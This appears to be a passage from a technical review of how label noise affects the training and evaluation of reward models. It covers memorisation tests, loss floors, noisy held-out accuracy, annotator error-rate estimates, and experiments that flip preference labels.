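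*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which a simple network moved from near the perfect model's accuracies to near the memoriser's. The network was trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with some labels replaced by wrong ones. With 20% of labels wrong, training accuracy after five epochs was 79.0%, and clean test accuracy peaked at 97.3% at about the same time. After 200 epochs, training accuracy was 99.2% and clean accuracy had fallen to 85.5%. With 40% wrong, clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 65.9%. The memoriser's clean accuracies would be 80% and 60%, so the network ended five or six points above them. Wrong labels take longer to memorise because patterns shared across the data dominate the early gradients.

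Memorised errors can also be concentrated in one part of the data. Nakkiran and Bansal divided CIFAR-10 into animals and objects, then labelled 30% of the cats as objects, which made 3% of all training labels wrong. A network that fitted every training label then classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, while its accuracy on other animals barely changed. Average accuracy over all held-out items would largely hide the errors on cats.

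### Two models that both score 68%

Suppose ε is 0.2 and a developer tests two reward models on 1,000 held-out pairs, 800 with correct labels and 200 with wrong ones.

One underfitted model has learned the obvious preferences but misses a subtle one, and it ranks 800 of the 1,000 pairs correctly. Because 20% of the labels are flipped at random, about 640 of those 800 pairs have correct labels. The model misranks the other 200 pairs, and about 40 of those have wrong labels that agree with it. It therefore agrees with about 680 of the 1,000 labels, which gives a noisy held-out accuracy of about 68%.

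The other model has fully memorised its training labels. Chen and colleagues assume that such a model misranks 20% of new pairs, so it also agrees with about 640 correct labels and 40 wrong ones. Even clean held-out labels wouldn't distinguish the two models, because both would score 80% on them.

Training accuracy separates the underfitted model from the memoriser. The underfitted model treats training pairs much as it treats new ones, so it scores about 68% on them, while the memoriser scores 100%. The underfitted model may need more capacity, longer training or more informative data. More capacity or longer training wouldn't help the memoriser, which may need earlier stopping or a loss that discourages fitting individual labels.

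### Reading training and held-out accuracy together

Each interpretation of training and held-out accuracy depends on its own assumptions, but for all of them the developer should compute training accuracy in a separate pass after training. Accuracy logged during the first epoch is usually measured on each batch before the model has learned from it, so it behaves more like held-out accuracy.

- **Training accuracy above 1 − ε.** The model reproduces some wrong labels. This requires only that ε is the actual share of wrong training labels. Correct labels can contribute at most 1 − ε to training accuracy, so wrong ones must supply the rest. If training accuracy is A, the model reproduces at least (A − 1 + ε)/ε of the wrong labels. At ε = 0.2 and A = 90%, that is at least half of them. If the flips are also random, the excess above 1 − ε points to memorisation. Without randomness, the model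 could have learned a rule that generates the errors.
- **Training and noisy held-out accuracy close together, both below 1 − ε.** The model has underfitted. This requires random flips and definite preferences. If many pairs are close calls, even the best possible model scores below 1 − ε.
- **Both accuracies close to 1 − ε.** The model has learned nearly all the preferences and memorised few errors, under the same assumptions. The held-out pairs must also resemble the pairs on which the developer will use the model.
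- **Training accuracy well above noisy held-out accuracy.** The model has memorised some labels, right or wrong, provided that both sets come from the same distribution and have the same error rate. To find out whether this has done harm, the developer can compare held-out accuracy with that of an earlier checkpoint. A sustained fall indicates overfitting.
- **Noisy held-out accuracy above 1 − ε by more than sampling error.** At least one assumption is wrong. The estimate of ε may be too high for the held-out labels, or the training and held-out sets may share systematic errors that the model has learned.

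A model can underfit and overfit at the same time. At ε = 0.2, a noisy held-out accuracy of 62% implies a clean accuracy of 70%. If training accuracy is 75%, 13 points above the noisy held-out accuracy, the model has memorised some labels but has also failed to fit many of the correct ones. Checking only whether training accuracy exceeds 80% would miss the memorisation.

Each of these readings uses ε, which developers often have to estimate from the noisy labels themselves.

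### Training loss and the entropy floor

Cross-entropy loss offers another check. Suppose a model ranks every pair correctly but has no information about which labels flipped. Its expected loss is lowest, as derived earlier, when it gives the better response a probability of 1 − ε. The loss then equals the entropy of the flips:

$$H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log(1-\varepsilon).$$

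With natural logarithms, the loss floor is 0.33 nats at ε = 0.1, 0.50 at ε = 0.2, 0.61 at ε = 0.3 and 0.67 at ε = 0.4. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69 nats.

A training loss clearly below the floor indicates memorisation, because a model can only reach such a loss by using information about individual labels. In the example with two models at 68%, the memoriser's training loss can approach zero. If the underfitted model gives each pair's higher-scoring response a 68% chance of being the labelled winner, its loss is 0.63.

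Nikolaou proves that any model that reproduces all its training labels must store the whole entropy of their noise. At ε = 0.2 that is 0.72 bits per pair, or about 7,200 bits for 10,000 pairs. The same reasoning covers partial memorisation. If the average training loss is 0.30 nats and the floor is 0.50, the model must store at least 0.20 nats of information per label, on average over repeated draws of the labels.

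A loss above the floor doesn't rule out memorisation. The model may have memorised some labels while performing poorly on others, and a model that scores each response separately may be unable to reach the floor without memorising. In the earlier example of three answers with 10% flips, the lowest loss possible with any set of scores was 0.35, while the floor was 0.33. Close calls raise the loss further, because their labels would be unpredictable even without flips.

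The developer also has to measure ordinary cross-entropy on the original labels, because label smoothing, target margins and added penalties all change the minimum loss. The floor has to be based on the error rate of the pairs being measured. Wang and colleagues saw training loss fall to zero on unusually reliable labels, and a floor based on the whole dataset's error rate would exaggerate how much noise the model had memorised from them. Sampling error matters less in a large dataset. At ε = 0.2, chance variation in the number of flips among 10,000 pairs shifts the perfect model's average loss by only about 0.006 nats.

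### Planting known flips

A developer can test directly for memorisation by reversing the labels on a small random sample of training pairs before training and recording which pairs they changed. After training, they count how often the model's ranking matches the reversed label.

A model will match some planted flips without memorising them. If its noisy held-out accuracy is 68%, it disagrees with the original label on 32% of unseen pairs. It should disagree equally often on similar training pairs whose planted flips it hasn't memorised, and each disagreement is a match with the flipped label. The expected share of matches without memorisation is therefore one minus the noisy held-out accuracy. At ε = 0.2, that is 20% for a perfect model and 32% for the underfitted one, while a full memoriser matches 100% of the flips. The test doesn't need clean labels or a known ε.

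Let M be the share of planted flips that the model reproduces and b the share it would be expected to reproduce without memorisation. The corrected score (M − b)/(1 − b) is 0 for no memorisation and 1 for full memorisation. If the model reproduces 66% of the planted flips and b is 32%, the score is 0.5.

Baygorrea and Gomes applied a similar correction to their digit experiments, using the true labels to calculate the chance level. It mattered most when every wrong label was the next digit. With 40% of labels wrong in this way, the network reproduced 21% of the errors after one epoch. It would have matched about 19% by chance, because it was already confusing some digits with the next one regardless of which labels were wrong.

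A small number of planted flips is enough to estimate the match rate. In a dataset of 50,000 pairs, reversing 2% of labels gives 1,000 planted flips, and the standard error of a 32% match rate is then about 1.5 points. If the label error rate ε was already 20%, it rises to 21.2% rather than 22%, because some of the reversals correct labels that were wrong.

Planted flips can also show whether a method for detecting errors works. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a method for correcting labels during preference optimisation, estimates the probability that each pair's label is wrong. When 20% of labels were planted flips, this estimate averaged 0.47 on them and 0.20 on the unmodified pairs. Given one pair of each kind, the estimate would be higher for the planted flip 73% of the time. Some of the unmodified labels may also be wrong. An independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 held-out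 pairs without planted flips.

This test detects only memorisation of random errors. A reward model that reproduces no more planted flips than expected could still have learned from its annotators to score longer answers higher.

### When memorisation does little harm

Large networks often generalise better than the memoriser's row predicts. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled digits to MNIST for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11% of the resulting labels were correct, so a full memoriser should have scored about 11% on clean test images, but their best network scored 91%. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels for every clean one, a network scored 85%, compared with the 18% expected of a memoriser.

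These networks probably hadn't memorised their training labels. In most of the experiments, the same image appeared many times with different random labels, so no network could have fitted them all. A comparison that used new images for the noisy examples gave almost identical results. The researchers also kept the number of clean labels fixed as they added noise, and the networks needed more clean labels at higher noise levels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, they needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. These results show that a network can learn the correct pattern from very noisy data, but they don't show that it can memorise the errors without harm. Clean labels still gave better accuracy than the same number of noisy ones.

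Benign overfitting, in which a model fits every training label, errors included, and still predicts well, is a more serious challenge. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) describes linear classifiers that fit all their noisy labels while their test error approaches the noise rate. At ε = 0.2, such a classifier would have 100% training accuracy but close to 80% accuracy on noisy held-out labels, which is what a perfect model would score on them. The known cases are fairly specialised. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all the results for neural networks require data with far more dimensions than examples.

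Tempered overfitting, in which memorisation reduces accuracy somewhat but doesn't ruin the model, seems more common. *Deep lifts* (2026) cites experiments in which networks that fit noisy labels typically behave this way, and *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) studies it for binary labels with independent flips, the kind of noise assumed here. The classic example is the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) notes that, with enough data, its error is at most twice the lowest achievable error. The memoriser's row is consistent with this bound, with a noisy error of 2ε(1 − ε), or 32% at ε = 0.2, against 20% for a perfect model.

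Nikolaou compared five methods that all reproduced 99.9% of their training labels. Each example had one informative feature and 16 irrelevant ones. Labels were flipped with probability 0.2 for half the inputs and 0.1 for the rest, so the best possible accuracy on noisy labels was 85%. The held-out accuracies below are calculated from the excess errors he reports for models trained on 4,096 examples.

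| Method | Training accuracy | Noisy held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 99.9% | 84.9% |
| Random forest | 99.9% | 84.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 99.9% | 78.6% |
| 1-nearest neighbour | 99.9% | 72.5% |
| Full-depth decision tree | 99.9% | 71.9% |

The memoriser formula, averaged over the two flip rates, predicts an accuracy of 75%, so it is not a lower bound. Nikolaou built memorise-and-smooth to show how memorisation can be harmless. It returns the stored label for any input it has seen, and for a new input it takes a majority vote among training examples with the same informative feature. It stores all the wrong labels, but they rarely affect its predictions on new inputs.

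Reward models also seem to do better than full memorisers. Verhoeven and colleagues saw training loss drop sharply at the start of each new epoch, and took this as evidence that their models had memorised the data. Yet held-out accuracy fell only from 65% after one epoch to 63% after three on one dataset, and from 72% to 69% on the other. If random flips alone kept the one-epoch accuracies below 100%, full memorisers would score about 55% and 60%. This comparison is rough because close calls and preferences the models failed to learn also lower the one-epoch accuracies.

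In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers trained reward models for five epochs with some labels replaced at random. Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, fell from 84.3% without added noise to 80.4% with 25% of labels replaced and 75.7% with 50%. If half the replacements were correct, the added error rates were 12.5% and 25%. A model that reversed its original rankings at those rates would score about 76% and 67%, both below the measured accuracies. Held-out accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether these models memorised the errors harmlessly or didn't memorise them at all, but training accuracy or a test with deliberately flipped labels could distinguish the two.

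To see whether memorised errors affect new pairs, a developer can also train two copies of a model on separate halves of the data and compare their rankings of unlabelled pairs. If both copies are memorisers of the kind Chen and colleagues describe, they make independent errors and agree on only 68% of pairs at ε = 0.2. Two perfect models always agree, but two underfitted models can also agree on almost all pairs if they miss the same preferences, so high agreement doesn't establish accuracy. The halves must not overlap, because copies trained on the same wrong labels would tend to make the same mistakes. Nikolaou used a measure based on this idea to choose among flexible models on 15 real datasets with label noise. The gap in accuracy between the model he chose and the best one was 60% smaller than when he chose by accuracy on a noisy validation set.

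## Measuring with a held-out set that contains errors

Most developers have no clean labels. They hold out part of the data they collected, so the held-out pairs contain the same annotators' mistakes as the training pairs. If the errors are random and there are enough pairs, developers can still use the held-out set to tell which of two models is better, but they need to know the error rate to tell how good either model is.

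### Why the better model still scores higher

Take two reward models with clean accuracies c₁ and c₂, and suppose every held-out label flips with the same probability ε. Each model's expected noisy accuracy is ε + (1 − 2ε)c, so the expected difference between them is

$$(1-2\varepsilon)(c_1 - c_2).$$

If ε is below one half, this has the same sign as c₁ − c₂. The model with the best expected noisy accuracy therefore also has the best clean accuracy, regardless of how many models are compared, how the developer trained them or how bad they all are. This also holds when careful judges would disagree about a pair. If they would split 70–30, random flips multiply the split's distance from 50–50 by the same factor of 1 − 2ε, so the model that best predicts the careful judges still has the best expected noisy accuracy.

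Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, prove this for any number of classes. They also prove the converse: uniform random errors are the only kind that preserve the order for every possible dataset and every possible set of models. For preference pairs with a definite right answer, their more general formula becomes

$$\text{noisy accuracy} = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,c - 2\,\text{Cov}(g, \eta),$$

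where η is the error rate on a particular pair, ε is its average, and g is 1 if the model ranks that pair correctly and 0 otherwise. The covariance is zero when every pair has the same error rate.

When it isn't zero, the order can reverse. In the earlier example, where the labels were correct for all the obvious pairs but wrong for 40% of the subtle ones, the model had a clean accuracy of 80% and a noisy accuracy of 76%. A second model that ranks 92% of the obvious pairs and 90% of the subtle ones correctly has a clean accuracy of 91% but a noisy accuracy of only 75%. Its noisy accuracy is lower because misranking an obvious pair always loses a match with the label, while misranking a subtle pair loses only a fifth of a match on average.

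Such reversals can't happen to a perfect model as long as no pair has an error rate above one half. Chen, Ye and colleagues prove a similar result in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020), and use a small example to show why it doesn't carry over to training accuracy. The example has eight possible inputs, and each label is wrong with probability one quarter. With one training example per input, a classifier can match all eight labels, including the errors, and have 75% clean accuracy. With 32 examples, labels for the same input contradict each other. The highest possible training accuracy is then 75%, and the classifier that reaches it is right about every input. Held-out accuracy doesn't need this much repetition to be reliable, because a model can't fit labels it hasn't seen.

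### Stopping when noisy accuracy falls

A developer can treat each checkpoint of a training run as a separate model and keep the one with the highest accuracy on the noisy held-out set. Toner and Storkey tested this on ten image datasets with artificial label errors, using six loss functions. They measured this accuracy after every epoch, stopped after ten epochs without improvement, and kept the best checkpoint. For comparison, they did the same with a clean held-out set.

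On handwritten digits with evenly spread label errors, a network trained to the end with cross-entropy scored 34.2% on clean test images. Using a noisy held-out set to decide when to stop training raised the score to 88.4%, and using a clean one raised it to 88.3%. For cross-entropy, stopping with the noisy set gave a score within 1.5 points of stopping with the clean set on nine of the ten datasets, and 4.2 points lower on the other. Six of the ten had uneven errors, for which the theorem gives no guarantee, and Toner and Storkey acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why the method worked there.

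Their headline result, that noisy stopping matched clean stopping in 93% of settings, depends on a lenient definition of a match. They count a match whenever the two uncertainty ranges across three runs overlap. In one setting, the noisy-stopping runs varied so widely that an average of 53.9% counted as matching one of 75.1%.

The method also failed badly for decision trees. With 42% of labels swapped between particular pairs of classes, the tree depth with the highest noisy accuracy had a clean accuracy 18 points below that of the best depth. A neural network trained on the same data peaked in noisy and clean accuracy at almost the same epoch. Checkpoints from one network differ mostly in how far they have moved from learning shared patterns to memorising individual errors, which may be why the two accuracies rise and fall together. The HH-RLHF reward model that Wang, Zheng and colleagues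 trained behaved similarly. Its accuracy against the original labels and its accuracy against GPT-4's labels peaked together.

Developers can also stop training too early. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with uneven label errors, a network trained to the end reached 89.6% accuracy. Early stopping gave 84.6% with a noisy held-out set and 85.4% with a clean one, so most of the loss came from stopping early rather than from errors in the held-out set. Toner and Storkey warn that when only about 5% of labels are wrong, clean accuracy can fall and then climb to a second, higher peak, a pattern called double descent, so a developer who stops at the first dip would miss the higher peak.

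### How many pairs it takes

At ε = 0.3, the factor 1 − 2ε is 0.4, so a two-point gain in clean accuracy shows up as only 0.8 points on noisy labels. Sampling error doesn't shrink to match. The HH-RLHF test set that Wu used has 8,552 pairs, and for a model with a noisy accuracy of 65%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{8552}} \approx 0.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

For two models tested on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points, almost as large as the gain.

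Testing both models on the same pairs is more precise. If they rank a pair the same way, they both match the label or both miss it, so the pair doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. Suppose the models disagree on 855 pairs, or 10% of the set. If one model is two points more accurate on clean labels and ε = 0.3, it should match the label on about 462 of these pairs and the other model on about 393. If the models were equally good, the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √855, or about 29, so a lead of 69 is more than two standard errors. McNemar's test is the standard version of this comparison.

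Wu's experiments show how much it helps to test both models on the same pairs. A reward model trained with 10% of its labels swapped ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels, and its accuracy was 0.9 points lower. That gap is about 2.5 standard errors when the models share test pairs, but only about 1.2 when they are tested on separate sets. Wu's McNemar tests reliably detected the swaps when at least 20% of the labels were swapped. Reliably detecting 10% required a test that used several training runs. Wu points out that developers rarely have several runs to compare, or a reference model they know was trained on clean labels.

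The number of pairs needed grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)². The table gives the number of clean labels that would distinguish two similar models as reliably as 8,552 noisy labels.

| Error rate | Equivalent number of clean labels |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 5,500 |
| 0.16 | about 4,000 |
| 0.3 | about 1,400 |
| 0.4 | about 340 |

If 30% of the labels are wrong, 1,400 pairs relabeled by careful judges would serve a developer as well as the whole noisy set.

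Chen, Ye and colleagues are more optimistic about small noisy sets. They show that with 1,000 labels, there is at least a 99% chance that a model's measured accuracy overstates its expected noisy accuracy by no more than 4.8 points. But at ε = 0.3, 4.8 points of noisy accuracy correspond to 12 points of clean accuracy, so a set of that size can rule out a bad model but is often too small to show which of two good models is better. The bound also assumes that the model was chosen in advance. If a developer uses the set to pick the best of 50 checkpoints, some of that checkpoint's lead will be due to luck, and they need fresh pairs to measure its accuracy.

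### One accuracy, many explanations

Suppose a reward model matches 75% of the held-out labels. It could be a perfect model tested on labels of which a quarter are wrong, or a mediocre one tested on perfect labels. Solving the conversion formula for clean accuracy gives

$$c = \frac{A - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon},$$

where A is the noisy held-out accuracy. At A = 75%, each error rate implies a different clean accuracy:

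| Error rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 78% |
| 0.10 | 81% |
| 0.15 | 86% |
| 0.20 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 100% |

Adding more held-out pairs gives a more precise estimate of the 75% but doesn't help identify which row applies. Training accuracy may not help either, because a perfect model with 25% of its training labels flipped and an underfitted model with correct labels can both score 75% on their training pairs. More capacity might improve the underfitted model but can't improve the perfect one.

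If the flips are random, a held-out accuracy of 75% still means that ε is at most 25% and clean accuracy is at least 75%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves the limit on clean accuracy under a weaker condition, which for preference pairs is that the model is right more often than wrong on the mislabeled pairs. A model that has learned its annotators' mistakes may not meet this condition.

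### Estimating the error rate from repeated labels

To choose a row in the table, a developer needs an estimate of ε, and the usual source is two people labelling the same pairs. If each makes independent errors at rate ε, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2q - 1}}{2}.$$

An agreement rate of 73%, typical of the published figures, gives an error rate ε of about 16%, so a perfect model would match about 84% of the labels. The assumptions behind this estimate matter much more than sampling error. The 1.5-point margin on the agreement rate of Ouyang and colleagues moves the estimate of ε by only about 1.1 points.

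The error rate ε depends on what annotators are judging. For *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, student annotators agreed on 70% of pairs when judging helpfulness and 86% when judging harmlessness. The formula gives error rates of 18% and 8%. In a dataset that mixes the two, a single error rate would be too low for the helpfulness pairs and too high for the harmlessness pairs.

Annotators also differ in skill. Someone who errs 5% of the time and someone who errs 30% of the time agree on 68% of pairs, from which the formula gives 20%, although their average is 17.5%. With three annotators who err independently, the agreement rates between them are enough to recover each person's error rate:

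$$1 - 2\varepsilon_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2q_{12}-1)(2q_{13}-1)}{2q_{23}-1}},$$

where q₁₂ is the rate at which annotators 1 and 2 agree. For larger groups, researchers can fit all the error rates at once by maximum likelihood, a long-established approach that *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites.

When equally skilled annotators tend to err on the same pairs, they agree more often than independence would predict, so the formula underestimates ε. In the dataset of obvious and subtle pairs, 20% of labels are wrong, but two annotators agree on 76% of pairs, so the formula gives only 14%. Xu, Walder and Xu prove a related limit for any number of classes. If one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right, their average accuracy is at most roughly the square root of their agreement rate, or 85% at 73% agreement. With only two options and equally skilled annotators,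 the formula gives a slightly tighter limit of 84%. Agreement sets no lower limit on accuracy, because annotators who all make the same mistake agree perfectly.

### When a pair has no right answer

The formula also assumes that one response in every pair is better. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead defines the truth for a pair as the share of the annotator population that prefers each response. Under this definition, if annotators have stable views, 73% agreement could occur without any errors.

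The highest accuracy a model can reach still depends on how the disagreement is distributed. If opinion splits 84–16 on every pair, two annotators agree 73% of the time, and a model that always picks the majority's choice matches 84% of labels. But agreement is also 73% if everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and opinion splits evenly on the rest, and then no model can match more than 73% of labels. Every other distribution with 73% agreement gives a maximum between these two. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues matched 72.4% of their annotators' labels, so they may have been anywhere from almost at the maximum to about 11 points below it.

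A model can therefore score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other, because it can predict the majority label while an individual annotator sometimes sides with the minority. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a study in which models scored 67% on a task where humans scored 57%. It also shows that when labels are so uncertain that each has close to a 60% chance of being right, experts and novices both score about 60%, so a test can hardly distinguish them.

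Three labels per pair aren't enough to determine how disagreement is distributed across pairs. In both of the cases above, three annotators would be unanimous on 59.5% of pairs. Four annotators would be unanimous on about 50% of pairs if opinion split 84–16 on every pair, and on about 53% if all the disagreement came from evenly split pairs.

Stiennon and colleagues in effect ran a version of this test when they took majority votes among three annotators, which raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement should have risen to about 78% if the disagreement had been spread evenly across pairs, and shouldn't have risen at all if the disagreement had all come from evenly split pairs. This suggests the ceiling for their summaries is closer to 83% than to 72%. The comparison covers only a subset of the data, and it can't detect mistakes that annotators share with researchers.

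Disagreement is more common on some kinds of pairs than others, however. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) divided human-verified pairs into objective ones and potentially controversial ones. Human-curated labels from a language model matched the original labels on 87% of the objective pairs and 77% of the controversial ones.

### What happened when RLTHF reversed the disputed labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a reward model's disagreements with its training labels to decide which labels were wrong. Their method asks people to label only the pairs that an AI annotator probably got wrong, and testing it required trustworthy labels. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that disagreed with the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, Stiennon and colleagues' dataset of Reddit summaries.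 They then used the reversed labels as the ground truth for all their experiments.

The disputed share is one minus the reward model's training accuracy, which must have been 75% on HH-RLHF and 80% on TL;DR. Treating every disputed label as wrong assumes that the reward model is perfect. If flips are random and the model hasn't memorised any, the conversion formula gives the effect of reversing 25% of the labels at other error rates.

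| Original error rate | Share of reversed labels that were wrong | Error rate after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 19% |
| 16% | 56% | 13% |
| 20% | 73% | 8% |
| 25% | 100% | 0% |

Reversing labels helps only if the original error rate is above about 15%. If the rate is 16%, as typical agreement rates suggest, reversing them would fix only slightly more labels than it broke.

To check whether reversal had helped, Xu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train one language model on the original labels and another on the reversed ones. They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. With the reversed labels, the win rate rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. They conclude that reversal corrected more labels than it made wrong.

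The gain on TL;DR is too small to support this. With 4,000 test samples, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is as large as the gain. The 4.7-point gain on HH-RLHF is much bigger than sampling error, though the paper doesn't report how much win rates vary between training runs.

Even a real gain wouldn't show that the disputed labels were wrong. After reversal, every label matches the ranking of a single reward model, and a language model may learn more from consistent labels even if many of them are mistaken. Claude may also share some of the reward model's preferences. Another result in the same paper makes it hard to treat win rate as a measure of label accuracy. The reward model that RLTHF produced for HH-RLHF agreed with the reversed labels on 89.6% of test pairs. Yet a language model trained on its labels had a win rate of 58.1%, compared with 55.7% for one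 trained on the reversed labels, which the paper treats as ground truth. Either the reversed labels still contained errors, or labels can produce a higher win rate without being more accurate.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues provide better evidence that some of the disputed HH-RLHF labels were wrong. In their check, GPT-4 rejected most of the labels that their reward models disputed strongly, but only about half of those with margins near zero. Xu and colleagues reversed every label with a margin below zero, so they probably corrected many labels with strongly negative margins but did little better than chance near zero. They don't report any human recheck of the reversed labels. If careful judges relabeled a random 400 of them without knowing which response had originally won, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, small enough to tell whether 56% or 73% of the original labels were wrong.

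## Language reward models trained on deliberately flipped labels

Researchers who flip labels know how many they flipped, but the dataset also had errors to begin with. If 16% of labels are already wrong and researchers flip a random 30% of all labels, about 36% will be wrong afterward, because some flips correct existing errors.

The table lists four experiments on language reward models with a controlled number of wrong labels. Only one tracks accuracy on the training labels. Without that measurement, a model that missed real preferences can look the same as one that learned the wrong labels.

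| Experiment | Reward models | Wrong labels | Measured on | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | 86 million and 2 billion parameters | 0–50% flipped at random | 8,552 held-out pairs with their original labels | Not reported |
| Shen and colleagues | 350 million to 7 billion parameters | Random flips, tabulated at 30% | Held-out pairs and RewardBench | Not reported |
| Sun and colleagues | Small networks and decision trees | 5–38%, mostly on close pairs | True reward of the best of 500 responses | Not part of the evaluation |
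| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | 8 billion parameters | 25–100% of labels redrawn at random | Validation pairs and benchmarks without added errors | Plotted |

### One pass over HH-RLHF

Wu trained reward models for one epoch on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, after randomly flipping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base, an 86-million-parameter network that processes text but doesn't generate it, and Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model. At each flip rate, Wu trained DeBERTa five times and Gemma three times. The test pairs kept their original labels, including the annotators' mistakes.

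DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels flipped, and fell to chance when 50% were flipped. It fell 17.4 points in total, so accuracy without added flips must have been about 67%.

These falls are smaller than memorisation would cause. A model that fully memorised the added errors would repeat them on new pairs, reversing a share *s* of the rankings it would otherwise have learned, and its accuracy would fall by 2*s* × 17.4 points.

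| Labels flipped | Measured fall in accuracy | Fall if the model copied every flip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 10.4 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 17.4 points |

The measured falls in accuracy could be due to weaker evidence in the labels, without any memorisation. Where preferences are weak, flipping a share *s* of labels reduces the information in a dataset by a factor of about (1 − 2*s*)², for the same reason that a noisy held-out set needs more pairs. At 30% flips, Wu's 160,800 labels would carry about as much information as 26,000 unflipped ones, or 16% of the dataset. Shen and colleagues found that their own models reached 95% of their final accuracy with 10–25% of HH-RLHF. DeBERTa with 30% flips kept 93% of its accuracy, close to what a dataset of that reduced size would give.

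The training schedule also makes memorisation less likely, because in a single epoch the model sees each label only once. But the model can still retain some information about the labels after one pass, as shown by the drop in training loss at the start of Verhoeven and colleagues' second epoch.

Wu could have settled whether the models underfit or overfit the flipped labels by testing each finished model on its own training labels. If DeBERTa memorised nothing and ranked 63% of training pairs as the original labels do, the same as on the test set, it should match about 55% of its training labels when 30% are flipped. A result well above 55% would show that it had memorised some labels. Without this test, the evidence favours underfitting but can't confirm it.

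### Changes that accuracy hides

With 10% of its training labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the original model, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6.1% of pairs must therefore have changed from matching the label to not matching it, and about 5.2% from not matching to matching. This nearly even split suggests that the flips mostly affected pairs on which the original model was close to guessing. Some of these changes would also occur between any two training runs.

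Wu also estimated the flip rate at which the average reward margin on the test set halves, which was 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. For a model that reaches the lowest expected loss, random flips at rate *s* multiply small margins by 1 − 2*s* and shrink large ones even more, so the average should halve at a flip rate of 25% or lower. DeBERTa's result is consistent with this, since a margin of 2.7 would halve at a flip rate of about 16%.

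Gemma's margins persisted at higher flip rates than the calculation predicts. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more flips, but the two models also differ in architecture and learning rate. No run used a flip rate between 30% and 50%, so the estimate for Gemma depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

The model's confidence fell along with its margins. Without added flips, it ranked 39.0% of test pairs correctly with high confidence, and at 50% flips it did so for almost none. Confident mistakes didn't become more common. They probably would have if the model had learned individual errors with large margins and applied them to similar new pairs.

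The models also seem to have relied more on length as the flip rate rose, which is another sign of underfitting. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 without flips, 0.22 at both 10% and 20%, and 0.29 at 30%. Length is easy to learn, so a model can still learn to prefer longer responses when flips make subtler preferences harder to learn.

Wu highlights a correlation of 0.39 between score and length at 50% flips. This is a Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, so it is not comparable with the 0.16, which is a Pearson correlation and uses the actual values. The Pearson correlation at 50% flips is 0.15. Labels flipped half the time contain no information about length, so a tendency to score longer responses higher must come from the pretrained network or from chance.

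### The puzzle of easy and hard pairs

In another test, Wu flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the "easy" pairs, which had the largest reward margins, or the "hard" pairs, which had the smallest. Flipping the hard pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both architectures and changed 40% of DeBERTa's rankings, almost as many as flipping half of all labels at random. Flipping the easy pairs left the signal largely intact and changed 23% of DeBERTa's rankings.

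The opposite result would have been easier to explain. Labels on closely matched responses are often not much better than random, as GPT-4's relabelling of HH-RLHF suggested, so reversing them should lose little information.

Suppose the labels are right on 90% of the easiest three-tenths of pairs, 70% of the middle four-tenths and 55% of the hardest three-tenths. Overall, 71.5% are right. Flipping the hard pairs lowers this only to 68.5%, while flipping the easy pairs lowers it to 47.5%, so most labels are wrong.

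Sun and colleagues found evidence that close pairs carry little signal in the first place. They scored ten responses to each prompt with a trusted reward model, then trained new reward models only on comparisons between the two middle-ranked responses. The new models often failed to pick better responses.

The size of the gradient does not support Wu's explanation for why flips on hard pairs would do more damage, which is that close calls contribute a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. Flipping a label changes the gradient by 1 on easy and hard pairs alike. A correct label on an easy pair has little effect once the model ranks that pair confidently. At a margin of 3, it pushes the margin up with a strength of only 0.05, but a flipped label pushes it down with a strength of 0.95. At a margin of 0, a correct label pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.5, and a flipped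 label pushes it down equally hard.

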